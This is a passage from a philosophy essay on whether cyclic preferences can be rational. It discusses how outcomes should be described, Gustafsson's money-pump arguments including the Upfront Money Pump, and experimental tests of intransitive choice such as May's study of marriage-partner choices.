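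The length of such a list doesn't show that the standard is wrong. Nobody could work through it before booking a holiday, but decision theorists usually describe an ideally rational agent and ignore the limits of real people. Mamou's better point is that Dreier's test doesn't explain which objects a person is choosing between, or why. The test can show that Maurice's distinction is consistent with his other preferences, but we need to know his motives before we can tell which comparisons to ask him about.

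### Leaving the description to another theory

Mamou thinks that decision theory shouldn't try to solve this problem. He points out that whenever a theorist describes a decision, we assume that the description includes everything relevant to the agent. He calls this assumption maximal relevance. For example, a textbook might describe a bet on drawing a red ball from an urn and list only the sums of money you could win. This assumes that you don't also enjoy looking at red balls. If you do, the outcomes should mention the colour as well as the money.

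To apply this to Maurice, we have to decide what he cares about before we judge him. His preferences are cyclic and irrational if the three destinations include everything relevant, but if the cowardice matters too, "home" is two outcomes and his preferences are transitive. Maurice can't claim both, because Mamou says we would then be assessing two different Maurices with two different decisions. Likewise, a person who cares only about kinds of fruit can't avoid having cyclic preferences among them by inventing a distinction afterwards.

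On this view, Broome's argument against the moderate Humean fails because it requires her to have a rule for describing outcomes. Her view only concerns which preferences are consistent once someone has described the outcomes, and she can leave the description to a separate theory, which Mamou calls a theory of representation. If one theory covered both description and consistency, we couldn't tell whether an apparent mistake came from a bad decision or a bad description.

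Mamou illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Most people preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the choice was between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, most preferred to take the chance. The two pairs of programmes offer the same numbers of survivors with the same probabilities. We can call these people inconsistent only if we assume that "saved" and "not die" mean the same thing to them, and that lives and deaths are all they care about. That assumption needs a defence, and Mamou doesn't think decision theory can provide one.

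Jeffrey's theory does not avoid the whole problem, even though it makes the desirability of a proposition independent of how we divide it. Suppose Maurice gives home without cowardice a utility of 4, Rome 3, mountaineering 2, and home with cowardice 1. If he thinks staying at home is as likely as not to be cowardly, the proposition "I stay at home" is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, which is between Rome and mountaineering. This ranking has no cycle, but it doesn't match his preferences in the original story. When someone offers him the mountains, he knows that staying at home would be cowardly, so he values it at 1 and chooses the mountains.

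Mamou considers whether Maurice ought to have taken the offer of "staying at home" at face value, without adding anything about cowardice. He thinks that someone who insisted on knowing exactly what every offer included would be odd but not irrational. Jeffrey's theory therefore doesn't exclude Maurice's distinction. It doesn't exclude Herb's either, because it lets him assign any utilities he likes to worlds in which he buys Fiat instead of Volkswagen.

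Some philosophers doubt that a preference could ever be completely described. The post *Rational Powers in Action II* gives the example of Mary, who prefers apples to pears but might still choose a good pear over a rotten apple. We could say that she prefers fresh apples, but she might also choose a succulent pear over a fresh apple that is dry and of low quality. The post claims that however we specify the preference, someone can find a case in which Mary would choose the pear. This is a problem for general preferences between kinds of fruit, but less of a problem for Mamou, who needs a sufficient description only of the particular apple and pear in front of Mary, not a rule that covers every apple.

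Filipović's objection seems more serious. If Herb sincerely cares whether Volkswagen was the alternative, maximal relevance requires us to include this in the description, and his preferences become transitive. A theory of representation might exclude the distinction, but then the theory would determine what is relevant instead of Herb. Mamou admits that the argument against Humeanism could return earlier, when we decide which descriptions are acceptable. He has shown that decision theorists can do their work without answering Broome, but Humeans still need an answer to him.

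### Frames as part of the outcome

Maurice's two ways of staying at home differ in at least one fact, since he refused Rome in one and the mountains in the other. Bermúdez would divide outcomes even more finely, counting the same event twice when the agent sees it in two ways. In *Against extensionality* (2022), he defends preferring A to B and B to C while knowing that A and C are the same outcome under different descriptions. He calls such preferences "quasi-cyclical" and the descriptions "frames".

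In *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, Dohrn (2024) discusses Bermúdez's example of Macbeth, who can kill King Duncan or spare him. Macbeth would rather fulfil his duty to Duncan than murder the king, but he would also rather bravely take the throne than back away from his resolution. If we ignore how the options are framed, he prefers sparing Duncan to killing him and killing him to sparing him. If we treat each framed outcome as a separate object of preference, there are four objects and no contradiction.

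Maurice could have quasi-cyclical preferences too. He might prefer a quiet weekend at home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to a cowardly weekend at home, while knowing that the quiet weekend and the cowardly one were the same weekend. Bermúdez would allow this if the frames met his minimum standard, which requires that they be consistent with each other and that none rest on false beliefs or similarly dubious sources.

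This standard would exclude Herb's theory about Italian shares, since the war gives no good evidence about their future returns. It wouldn't obviously exclude his plain dislike of Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, because that dislike doesn't rest on a belief. But Bermúdez doesn't think every framing effect is rational. He defends quasi-cyclical preferences as a complex response to a complex situation, and buying shares for their return doesn't seem very complex. To exclude Herb on these grounds, though, we have to judge the situation ourselves instead of relying on his account of it.

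Bermúdez's critics mostly accept that people can look at the same choice in several ways, but deny that this gives them conflicting preferences. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, suggest that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. Macbeth likes the throne and dislikes the murder, but both are aspects of killing Duncan, so he still has to decide whether he prefers that to sparing him.

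Bermúdez replies that people can't always combine their reasons into one overall preference. Some reasons have force only within a frame, and weaken when the person steps back from it. He also takes regret as a sign that someone still has both preferences, as when Macbeth feels remorse after murdering Duncan. Dohrn points out that Macbeth's preference may instead have changed after the murder, or another desire may have outweighed his strong desire not to commit it.

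Dohrn's main objection uses Bermúdez's own argument against him. Bermúdez thinks true cycles are irrational because a person who has one can never do what they most prefer. Dohrn argues that Macbeth has the same problem, because he prefers taking the throne if he spares Duncan and prefers doing his duty if he kills him.

Dohrn uses Jean Valjean, from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, to illustrate what frames can and can't do. Valjean must decide whether to give himself up to save a man who faces punishment for Valjean's own offences. If he does, he will ruin a community that depends on his business and charity. He spends a night considering the choice under different frames. Dohrn agrees that this can be a rational way to do justice to a difficult situation. But by morning Valjean has to act, and having preferences in both directions doesn't help him do so.

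One suggested solution is that people act on whichever frame is most salient. Dohrn replies that Valjean's decision would then depend on which description happened to be on his mind. If there were a good way to choose the right frame, he could use it to form a single preference and wouldn't need the quasi-cyclical ones. I doubt Bermúdez would accept Dohrn's close link between preference and action, since he considers preferences psychological states. But if a division of outcomes leaves people without guidance, ranking those outcomes loses much of its purpose.

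### Limits from the agent and limits from outside

Filipović argues that these difficulties aren't accidental. He thinks that limits based on the agent's interests allow too much redescription, and that limits based on anything else require a further theory of what people may reasonably care about.

When the limit depends on the agent's interests, the same interests determine both which outcomes to distinguish and how to rank them. If Herb puts Fiat in two places in his ranking, he has some reason for doing so, and that reason also entitles him to count Fiat as two outcomes, which removes the conflict. Filipović thinks this will happen in nearly every case, because he assumes anyone with intransitive preferences must value some outcome differently depending on the alternative.

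That assumption is false. In *Sources of transitivity*, Muñoz (2022) shows that "better than" can form a cycle even if each thing's value never changes, and the same reasoning applies to preferences. Suppose someone ranks fruits by taste, price and juiciness, and prefers whichever of two does better on most of these.

| Feature | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Apple | Banana | Orange |
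| Price | Banana | Orange | Apple |
| Juiciness | Orange | Apple | Banana |

Suppose someone prefers the apple to the banana for its taste and juiciness, the banana to the orange for its taste and price, and the orange to the apple for its price and juiciness. Their preferences are cyclic, but they don't care which fruit they turned down. If they describe their interests honestly, they have no reason to treat the apple as a different outcome depending on the alternative, and both Dreier and Mamou can call their preferences irrational. Limits based on the agent's interests therefore still forbid some cycles, but not Herb's if he really cares about the alternative.

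Limits that don't depend on a person's own view can forbid more distinctions. Broome can say that Herb's distinction doesn't matter, even if Herb thinks it does. Filipović objects that this is a claim about which preferences are reasonable, and that it can't be derived from transitivity or any other rule of consistency. Whether a distinction matters may also depend on local facts, such as what people in Maurice's community regard as cowardly. Two people could then have the same preferences for the same reasons, but only one of them would be rational.

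Filipović also thinks that such a limit makes transitivity less obvious as a requirement. Many people find it self-evident that preferences should be transitive, but it is less self-evident that they should be transitive under the correct description, especially if that description leaves out something the agent cares about. An agent who follows the requirement might then satisfy fewer of their own interests.

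These are real problems for a moderate Humean, who hoped to criticise people without judging what they want. They are smaller for Broome, who argues that we can't avoid such judgements. The dependence on local facts also seems less worrying than Filipović suggests. Whether an apple is the last in the basket is a local fact too, and nobody thinks good manners are unreasonable because they depend on it. It is harder for Broome to answer someone who understands all the facts and still cares about a difference that Broome considers irrelevant.

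Another way to keep transitivity from becoming empty is to allow finely divided outcomes but restrict the utilities that people may assign to them. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) examines how well redescription handles several well-known counterexamples, including Sen's. Discussing the article, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says he would keep the simple rule of expected utility and constrain the utility function. He notes that Mongin and Baccelli had earlier called it "utterly unpractical" to model regret this way, and grants that they may be right for some purposes.

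A small model of regret shows what such a constraint could achieve. Let v(x) be how much someone likes x in itself, and suppose that the value of having x after refusing y is:

u(x, having refused y) = v(x) + r(v(x) − v(y))

The function r increases with the difference, so people feel worse if they refused something they like more. If v(x) is greater than v(y), both terms are greater for x than for y, and the person chooses x. The description of each outcome includes the rejected option, but choices between two certain options always follow the order of v, so they can't form a cycle.

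This constraint excludes the fruit cycle and Herb's cycle, but it also excludes Maurice's, because cowardice doesn't depend only on how much he likes each destination. We could allow for Maurice by subtracting something whenever he stays at home after refusing the mountains. But then Herb will want to subtract something whenever he buys Fiat after refusing Volkswagen, and we again need a reason to treat the two cases differently.

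### Giving up transitivity for some choices

Filipović proposes dividing outcomes less finely. He would describe them as things that people can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of what else was on offer. A trip to Rome is then the same outcome whether the alternative was staying home or going to the mountains. Feelings that depend on the alternative become reasons for a preference instead of parts of the outcome. On this description Maurice's preferences are cyclic, but Filipović accepts that they can still be rational. He concludes that rationality requires transitivity only in some domains.

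These outcomes can include some history, so they are less coarse than the object types in the fruit example. Filipović follows Dreier in distinguishing $100 that someone stole from $100 that someone received as a gift. But this makes it harder to say why the rejected option should be left out. Once Maurice has turned down the mountains, his refusal is also part of history, and he may still be ashamed of it a year later. Filipović needs a reason to include the theft but not the refusal, and it can't just be that the theft matters more to the agent.

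If Maurice has no best option, he also needs some other way to choose. Filipović draws on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who judges decision rules by how accurate, frugal and efficient they are in a given environment. One such rule, similar to what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, is to go through the options and take the first acceptable one. If Maurice finds all three destinations acceptable, he takes whichever he considers first. The same rule would let the person with the fruit cycle choose from a bowl of all three fruits, where their preferences give no guidance.

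The rule gives this guidance without using Maurice's preferences. If home comes first and the mountains second, he stays at home and is a coward by his own standards. His cycle seemed rational because he had a good reason for each choice, but the rule leaves out the reason he cares about most. A person indifferent among the three destinations could follow it just as well. Filipović presents the rule only as an example and leaves open which rule is best, but any replacement should explain how Maurice's reasons affect what he does.

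It is also unclear whether Herb's preferences would be irrational under the proposal. Filipović thinks cyclic preferences can be rational when people rank options by several characteristics that matter only in some comparisons, and this describes Herb's preferences as well as Maurice's. He could answer that a rule for choosing shares should earn money, and that Herb's distinctions don't help with that. This answer works because we know what success means for an investor. But to judge a rule for choosing holidays, we have to decide what makes a holiday go well, and whether avoiding cowardice is part of it. Deciding that requires the kind of further theory that Filipović thought Broome needed.

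He doesn't think replacing transitivity alone with a weaker axiom would solve the problem, because theorists also use redescription to defend other axioms, including independence and continuity. If we weakened all of them, the resulting theory would put few constraints on any choice. Limiting the domain at least keeps transitivity at full strength where it applies, such as in Alice's trades in apples and oranges if she cares only about how much fruit she has.

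Filipović's other reason for keeping outcomes coarse is that people can trade coarse outcomes. A person can sell a ticket to Rome but not the state of having stayed at home without being a coward. He thinks that if transitive preferences are valuable because they protect people from paying for trades that lead back to where they started, those preferences must be over tradable things like tickets.

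## Money pumps and the level of description they need

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone with what they started with, but less money. Suppose the person with the fruit cycle has an apple and $10, and pays a trader ten cents for each swap, first to an orange, then to a banana and then back to an apple. They now have an apple and $9.70, and the trader can start over.

The first published example appears in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes 1955), which credits the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In the example, Mr S. can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He thinks one step in rank is worth more than $500, but he would take the lowest rank over the highest for an extra $1,000. The head of department lets him move from assistant to associate professor for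 a small payment, and then to full professor for another $25. The head of department then offers him the assistant professorship again for a further payment.

The story ends there. It follows a simpler argument, that a rational person doesn't choose an option when they prefer another available one, but Mr S. prefers another whichever he chooses. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson suggests that the story may only have been meant to illustrate this argument, by showing that Mr S. would regret any choice. By 1965 other writers were describing the full circle of trades, in which a person pays for something they already had.

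Davidson and colleagues also count the same thing at two times as two alternatives, much as Debreu does with dated goods. If we did this with apples, someone who traded one away would never get back what they started with. So anyone who uses a money pump to criticise cyclic preferences has to explain why the first apple and the last one count as the same alternative.

### Working backwards from the last offer

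The trader's three offers work only on people who consider each offer on its own. Gustafsson thinks a convincing pump must work on someone who knows the whole series in advance, because anyone can lose money to a trader who knows more than they do. Someone who knows the series can use backward induction, working out what they would do at the last offer, using that prediction to decide about the offer before it, and continuing back to the first.

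| Offer, each for ten cents | If they accept | If they refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: an apple for the banana | Apple and $9.70 | Banana and $9.80 | Accept |
| Second: a banana for the orange | Apple and $9.70, after the third offer | Orange and $9.90 | Refuse |
| First: an orange for the apple | Orange and $9.90, after refusing the second offer | Apple and $10 | Accept |

At the third offer, the person would pay for the apple. Accepting the banana at the second offer would therefore leave them with an apple and $9.70. They prefer an orange to an apple, and would also have more money if they kept the orange, so they would refuse the banana. So if they accept the orange at the first offer, they will keep it. They pay ten cents for a fruit they prefer to the one they had, and the trader gets nothing more.

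In *a confusion about preference orderings*, nostalgebraist also argues that people who plan can avoid a pump, and that people who can't plan do badly even without a cycle. Suppose someone has a banana, prefers apples to bananas and bananas to oranges, and knows that the only person with an apple will trade it only for an orange. If they plan, they will swap the banana for an orange and then the orange for the apple. If they refuse every trade that leaves them worse off, even briefly, they will keep the banana. nostalgebraist concludes that the lack of planning causes both the pump and the failure to get the apple.

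It is less clear what a planner with cyclic preferences should aim for. nostalgebraist admits not knowing where such an agent should stop, and suggests that this may be the real reason to avoid cycles, since planning requires some order of preference. This argument is close to the simpler one about Mr S. and doesn't require any trades.

Gustafsson has other pumps that do work on people who plan ahead. In one, the trader makes three offers in total and repeats any offer the person refuses. The swap from banana to apple costs ten cents, and the others are free. A person who refuses the first or second swap will end up with a banana. They prefer an apple even at that price, so they knowingly accept all three swaps and end up with the apple they started with, ten cents poorer.

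But this reasoning assumes that the person would trust themselves to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. Suppose they predict that after accepting the first swap they would foolishly keep the orange. Accepting then leads to an orange and refusing leads to a banana, so they should refuse. That makes accepting irrational, so the mistake they predict would happen only after another mistake. Gustafsson thinks people can't be rationally required to trust themselves in that situation.

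### Paying at the start

To avoid this problem, Gustafsson and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz designed the Upfront Money Pump, in which the trader asks for the money first. The person has an apple, and the trader offers to leave for ten cents and let them keep it. If they refuse, the trader offers a free swap of the apple for a banana. If they refuse that too, the trader offers a free swap of the apple for an orange. The trader leaves once the person accepts an offer or has refused all three.

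| Offer | If they accept | If they refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: an orange for the apple | Orange | Apple | Accept |
| Second: a banana for the apple | Banana | Orange, after the third offer | Accept |
| First: keep the apple for ten cents | Apple, ten cents poorer | Banana, after the second offer | Accept |

The person would take the orange at the third offer because they prefer it to the apple. The second offer is therefore a choice between a banana and an orange, and they would take the banana. The first is then a choice between a banana and an apple that costs ten cents, and they pay for the apple. They could have kept both the apple and the money by refusing all three offers.

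Accepting an offer ends the series, so this argument doesn't depend on what the person would do after a mistake. Suppose a rational person could reach the third offer without making a mistake. They would take the orange there, and would know this when they refused the second offer. Refusing it would therefore mean choosing an orange over a banana, against their own preference, which is a mistake. So a rational person who reached the second offer without a mistake would take the banana. They would know this when they refused the first offer, so refusing it would mean choosing a banana over an apple at ten cents, which is also against their preference. A rational person would therefore accept the first offer and pay the ten cents.

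If the cycle stays the same when the person has a little more money, Gustafsson can lengthen the series of offers until they pay over a million dollars for the apple. He can also adapt the pump to a cycle of any length by adding an offer for each extra kind of fruit.

### The assumptions behind the pump

Several assumptions support the conclusion that the cycle is irrational:

- A small payment does not reverse a preference. If someone prefers an apple to a banana, there is some sum they could pay for the apple and still prefer it.
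- The person's preferences stay the same throughout, and they know all the offers in advance.
- Only the options they can still reach matter to a choice, whatever they have refused before.
- They choose rationally, and expect to go on doing so, at every offer they could reach without an irrational choice.
- It is irrational to knowingly pay a trader for something one could have kept for free.
- If a set of preferences would force someone to be irrational in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.
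- The series of offers is possible.

Someone who rejects the first assumption and refuses to pay for anything would escape every pump. But a person who won't pay a cent to swap a banana for an apple hardly seems to prefer the apple. A better objection is that the smallest coin might be more than the person would pay for a trade. Gustafsson replies that the trader could ask for a small chance of a payment instead. The trader would then profit only sometimes but would never lose.

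The third assumption rules out keeping a resolution for its own sake. The person could decide at the start to refuse every offer, and would keep the apple if they stuck to this. But they would have to turn down an orange at the last offer, and Gustafsson thinks this is irrational if they still prefer the orange. If the resolution has changed that preference, they avoid the money pump only because their preferences are no longer cyclic. They may instead care about keeping resolutions, but then "an apple, having kept my resolution" is a different outcome from "an apple", which is another case of redescription.

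The philosopher Brian Hedden defends people who lose out through a series of choices by comparing them to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, yet neither is irrational. A person's earlier and later selves may also lose out without being irrational. Gustafsson answers that the two players want different things, whereas the person with the fruit has the same preferences at every offer and always knows what they did before.

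The fifth assumption treats paying a trader for what one could have kept as a sign of irrationality. Gustafsson doesn't treat missing a gain the same way, because people with ordinary preferences can't always avoid it. In one example, each offer in an endless series adds a little money, but anyone who accepts them all must give everything back and pay a fee. Someone with ordinary preferences seems to have a reason to accept each offer, and so to lose. Gustafsson argues that they can't be required to accept every offer, because if they foresaw doing so they would refuse the first. Wherever they stop, though, they could have had more.

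The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggests a different solution, avoiding any choice that may lead to something you would reject if you could pick directly from everything available. The person would reject an apple at ten cents, because the free apple is better than both the ten-cent apple and everything the ten-cent apple is better than. Under this rule, the person should therefore refuse the trader's first offer. Gustafsson replies that the argument from mistakes still shows that someone with these preferences is required to pay. He also gives a money pump that works on people who follow Ahmed's rule.

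Suppose the person holds a ticket that gives them an equal chance of an apple, a banana or an orange. After the draw, the trader will offer, for twenty cents, to swap whatever they win for the fruit they prefer to it. They would swap an apple for an orange, a banana for an apple, and an orange for a banana. So they still have an equal chance of each fruit, but they will certainly be twenty cents poorer. If the trader offers before the draw to stay away for ten cents, they should pay. Ahmed's rule doesn't help, because paying and refusing both lead to something worse than the free ticket.

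This seems to show particularly clearly what is wrong with the cycle. The person counts every swap as an improvement, but together the swaps leave the chances unchanged.

### An apple that could have been free

The last defence against the money pump, which the philosopher Frederic Schick raised in 1986, is to deny that the apple at the end is the one the person could have kept. Someone might prefer an apple at ten cents to a banana, but prefer a banana to "an apple I paid ten cents for when I could have kept it for free". They would refuse the trader's first offer and take the banana at the second, without paying anything. They could still have cyclic preferences among plain apples, bananas and oranges.

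To avoid the emptiness problem, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if reason requires indifference between them, which is close to Broome's limit. He therefore has to show that it is irrational to care whether the apple could have been free.

He argues that the free apple is a sunk cost, meaning a loss that no later choice can undo. At the last offer in the circle of three paid swaps, the person has a banana and can buy an apple. They can no longer keep the first apple for free, so the fact that they once could shouldn't affect whether they now want an apple or a banana.

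This is persuasive for the circle of swaps, but in the Upfront Money Pump the person hasn't yet lost anything when the trader asks for ten cents. Gustafsson replies that if the person refuses, they can no longer be money-pumped, since the remaining swaps are free. A dislike of pumps would then not affect their later choices, and they would take the banana. They can predict this at the start, so they know they won't keep the apple for free and should treat it as already lost.

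That is harder to accept. The free apple is out of reach only because of the preferences that Gustafsson wants to show are irrational. To fault the person for paying for something they could have kept, he has to count the free apple as available, yet he tells them to disregard it when they decide whether to pay. These claims are consistent, because he blames the preferences and not the decision to pay. But someone who resents paying off traders may think the resentment is a good reason to refuse.

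Gustafsson acknowledges that he restricts what people may care about, and that this departs from a purely formal decision theory. His pump therefore can't show a moderate Humean that the fruit cycle is irrational whatever else the person cares about. It is more effective against someone who cares only about the kind of fruit and the money. They have no further preference to appeal to, and by their own standards they have paid ten cents to end up with the same apple they started with.

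### Maurice and the stolen shirt

A trader can apparently pump Maurice even after we split "home" into staying home with cowardice and staying home without it. As before, home is worth 4 to him without cowardice and 1 with it, while Rome is worth 3 and mountaineering 2. Suppose Maurice has a place on a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to swap it for a trip to Rome, and a little more to give up Rome and stay at home. The trader then offers him the mountains again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time and goes mountaineering.

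In a passage that Filipović quotes, Broome compares this to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Maurice pays to go from a value of 2 to 3, and again from 3 to 4. Then the trader's offer reduces the value of staying at home to 1 without giving him anything in return, and he pays again only to get back to 2. Broome calls this "sharp practice" and thinks that rationality can't protect anyone from it, so it is no evidence that Maurice is irrational.

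Filipović denies that the trader has cheated. The trader knows nothing that Maurice doesn't, and only makes offers. If money pumps are supposed to show why transitive preferences are worth having, he argues, then transitive preferences ought to protect people from trades like these.

Foresight removes much of this disagreement. If Maurice knows all three offers in advance, he can predict that giving up Rome would lead to another payment and a trip to the mountains. He prefers Rome to the mountains, so he stops trading once he has Rome, having paid once for something he wanted. A planner with the fruit cycle would also avoid completing the circle of trades.

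The Upfront Money Pump separates the two cases. Suppose Maurice is at home, and the trader asks for a small payment to leave him there. If he refuses, the trader will offer Rome and then, if he refuses Rome, the mountains. Maurice would accept either offer if it were made, so refusing to pay would lead to Rome. If paying the trader to go away isn't itself cowardly, Maurice should pay, because staying at home is then worth nearly 4 and Rome only 3. But he could not have had the same outcome for free, because refusing every offer would have left him at home as a coward, which is worth 1.

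Maurice is paying to prevent an unwelcome offer, much as people pay protection money. This is unfortunate, but it isn't evidence that his preferences are inconsistent. If paying would be cowardly too, he refuses and goes to Rome. The person who cares only about kinds of fruit has no such excuse, because refusing every offer would have left them with the apple they paid for.

If Maurice failed Dreier's test because he preferred the mountains even to home without cowardice, his preferences would still be cyclic. Gustafsson argues that a money pump is still possible, even though nobody can offer Maurice "home, having refused Rome" against the mountains. Maurice may reasonably care about the cowardice but not about the refused alternative itself, so we can describe the outcome as "home without being a coward". Someone could offer him that against the mountains in suitable circumstances.

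Filipović thinks that pumps' need for tradable outcomes creates a difficulty for defenders of transitivity. Pumps apply to outcomes like trips and shares, but so do counterexamples like Maurice. Describing outcomes more finely removes the counterexamples, but he thinks the pumps then no longer apply either. He adds that pumps assume people always choose what they prefer. Someone who settled for the first acceptable option could have cyclic preferences and never start the cycle of trades.

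Filipović is right about outcomes that mention the rejected option. But people can trade some things that are specified in great detail, such as a seat at a particular concert on a particular night. So whether a money pump applies depends on which details an outcome includes, not just on how many.

### Money in the state and tickets for shirts

nostalgebraist's argument in *a confusion about preference orderings* starts with a diagram of three states, A, B and C, with arrows pointing in a circle from each state to one the agent prefers. The states include everything the agent cares about, including money, so an agent that returns to A is exactly as well off as before, even if it has gone round 10,000 times.

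If the agent also cares about money, the amount has to be part of the state. Suppose each swap costs a dollar. The person with the fruit then goes from an apple and $10 to an orange and $9, then a banana and $8, then an apple and $7. They haven't returned to their starting state, and further trades would leave them with even less money. They could return to it only if the missing $3 appeared by magic, in which case they could repeat the cycle as often as they liked without loss. nostalgebraist concludes that whatever is wrong with the cycle depends on facts about the world outside the agent, in particular that money doesn't appear by magic.

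This is a good account of why the trades cost the person something, but including the money doesn't make their preferences consistent. Write (A, 10) for an apple and $10, and so on. If they would accept each swap at a dollar and also prefer more money to less, they have the preferences:

(A, 10) ≻ (A, 7) ≻ (B, 8) ≻ (O, 9) ≻ (A, 10)

The preferences still form a cycle, even though the trades don't return the person to their starting point. The cycle now has four links instead of three, and no utility function fits it. Whether the person can find $3 affects what they lose, but they have no ranking either way.

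The commenter who defends complete histories as the objects of preference would accept that someone could like a history in which they keep paying to go round in a cycle. nostalgebraist objects that money pumps would then make no sense, because they involve several decisions and assume that the agent's preferences stay fixed between them.

In reply, the commenter extends the example of the person who pays to change shirts every Saturday and Monday. This person isn't caught in a money pump, because they get the shirt they want on each day. But suppose they prefer yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green on weekdays. They have a ticket for a red shirt next Monday. They trade it for a yellow ticket, trade that for a green one, and then pay a dollar to trade the green ticket for the original red one.

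Their preferences concern what they wear on particular days and how much money they have, so the outcomes are described in more detail than "a red shirt". Yet they end up with the same shirt on the same Monday and a dollar less, so they would have preferred not to trade. If they foresaw the whole series of trades, they could stop early, as with the fruit, but the trader could use the same tickets in an Upfront Money Pump.

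Vouchers also address the point about time that Davidson and colleagues raised. An apple now and an apple in five minutes may be different alternatives, but a voucher for an apple at noon on Monday represents the same alternative before and after the trades. Because nobody eats anything during the trades, an agent that gets tired of fruit it has recently eaten would have no reason to trade in a circle. Given what it will have eaten by Monday, it ranks the three fruits from best to worst, and would stop trading once it held the best voucher. An agent with truly cyclic preferences would accept every swap if it considered the offers one at a time.

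A voucher could also specify that the fruit must be fresh, or that the trader won't offer the rejected fruit later. It can't fix what the holder has turned down, because every trade involves turning something down. If someone enjoys an apple less after refusing an orange, trading away an orange voucher may change how much they want the apple voucher. The commenter's condition for a pump is therefore that the choices made during the trades must not change which outcomes the person prefers. Outcomes can include dates, circumstances and quality, as long as the trades don't change those details.

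The same condition applies to someone who enjoys going in circles. A trader who charges them for each step of a journey they love doesn't exploit them. But the commenter points out that the trader could instead offer them choices about whether to make such a journey during some future period, so that they trade whole journeys. If their preferences among whole journeys are cyclic, the trader can exploit them.

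### Whether people lose money this way

If money pumps were common, we might expect to find people who had lost money to them. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, argue that there is little evidence that inconsistency makes people much worse off, or that people would fail to learn to avoid any harm it did. They also argue that rules of behaviour that suit people's circumstances can produce inconsistent choices. According to Filipović, they looked at over 100 studies of people violating the axioms of rationality and found no evidence that anyone had been money-pumped.

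This is weak evidence that nobody could exploit such people. A trader would need to know someone's cycle, have all the goods and make the offers in the right order, and few people meet such a trader. Even someone with a stable cycle might notice after one round that they had the same fruit and less money, and refuse to continue. Refusing would limit their losses, but they would still have no consistent ranking of the fruit.

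The review does count against the idea that transitive preferences are valuable mainly because they save people money, but Gustafsson doesn't rely on that idea. He assumes that whether someone's preferences are rational can't depend on whom they meet, so his argument only requires that a money pump be possible. For the same reason, his argument isn't affected if cyclic preferences sometimes have good effects.

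Filipović replies that practical rationality ought to have some practical importance, and that people who are unlikely to meet an exploiter have little reason to worry about one. This is a fair objection to recommending transitivity as a precaution. But a possible pump can still reveal a conflict in a person's preferences. The person with equal chances of three fruits is willing to pay for swaps that leave those chances unchanged, even if no one ever offers to trade.

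## Experiments on cyclic choice in people

Few people seem to lose money to a money pump, but people might still have cyclic preferences. Psychologists and economists have looked for such preferences since the 1950s, usually by asking people to choose between two options at a time. A single cycle of three choices is weak evidence, since tossing a coin for each choice can also produce one. Experimenters therefore often offer the same choices repeatedly, but people don't always choose the same way each time. If someone takes the apple over the banana on 14 days out of 20 and the banana on the other six, the experimenter has to decide what that person prefers.

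### Majority choices and single rankings

On one view, people prefer whatever they choose more than half the time. P(A over B) is the probability that someone chooses A when the options are A and B. Transitivity then means that if P(A over B) and P(B over O) are both at least 1/2, so is P(A over O). Psychologists call this condition weak stochastic transitivity.

A person can violate this condition without ever having a cyclic preference. For example, someone might hold one of three rankings throughout each day, and hold each ranking on a third of days.

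| Ranking that day | Apple or banana | Banana or orange | Orange or apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ O | A | B | A |
| B ≻ O ≻ A | B | B | O |
| O ≻ A ≻ B | A | O | O |

Suppose each choice is equally likely to follow any of three rankings, from best to worst: apple, banana, orange; banana, orange, apple; or orange, apple, banana. The apple is then chosen over the banana two times in three, as is the banana over the orange and the orange over the apple. The majority choices form a cycle, although every ranking is transitive. Voting theorists call the same result Condorcet's paradox when three voters each hold one of these rankings and a majority prefers each fruit to the next.

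Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, propose testing directly whether someone's choices could come from a mixture of strict rankings. In their model, P(A over B) is the total probability of all the rankings that put A above B. A strict ranking can include at most two of A ≻ B, B ≻ O and O ≻ A, because all three together would be a cycle. The average number it includes therefore can't exceed two either:

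P(A over B) + P(B over O) + P(O over A) ≤ 2

This is a form of the triangle inequality, and a matching condition applies to the reverse cycle. The person in the table just meets the limit, since three probabilities of 2/3 sum to exactly 2. For a person with probabilities of 0.8, the sum is 2.4, and no mixture of rankings fits. If that person always has a strict preference between any two of the fruits, they must have the cycle at least 40% of the time, because the cycle contributes 3 to the average and a ranking contributes at most 2.

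Some people pass the test of majority choices but fail this one. Suppose someone chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over O 90% of the time, and A over O 70% of the time. The majority choices are transitive, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. If the choices came from a mixture of rankings, someone with the first two percentages would choose A over O at least 80% of the time.

### Marriage partners and gambles

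The mathematician Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns*, asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. X is better than Y in two of the three qualities, Y is better than Z in two, and Z is better than X in two, so anyone who chooses by counting qualities will have cyclic preferences.

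The students chose X over Y by 39 to 23, Y over Z by 57 to 5, and Z over X by 33 to 29. Seventeen made all three majority choices, which form a cycle, and nobody made the reverse cycle. If the students had chosen by tossing coins, the two cycles would have been about equally common. But each student saw each pair only once, and the group was almost evenly divided between X and Z. A student who ranked X over Y over Z, but could barely separate X from Z, would need only one slip to produce the observed cycle and two to produce the reverse.

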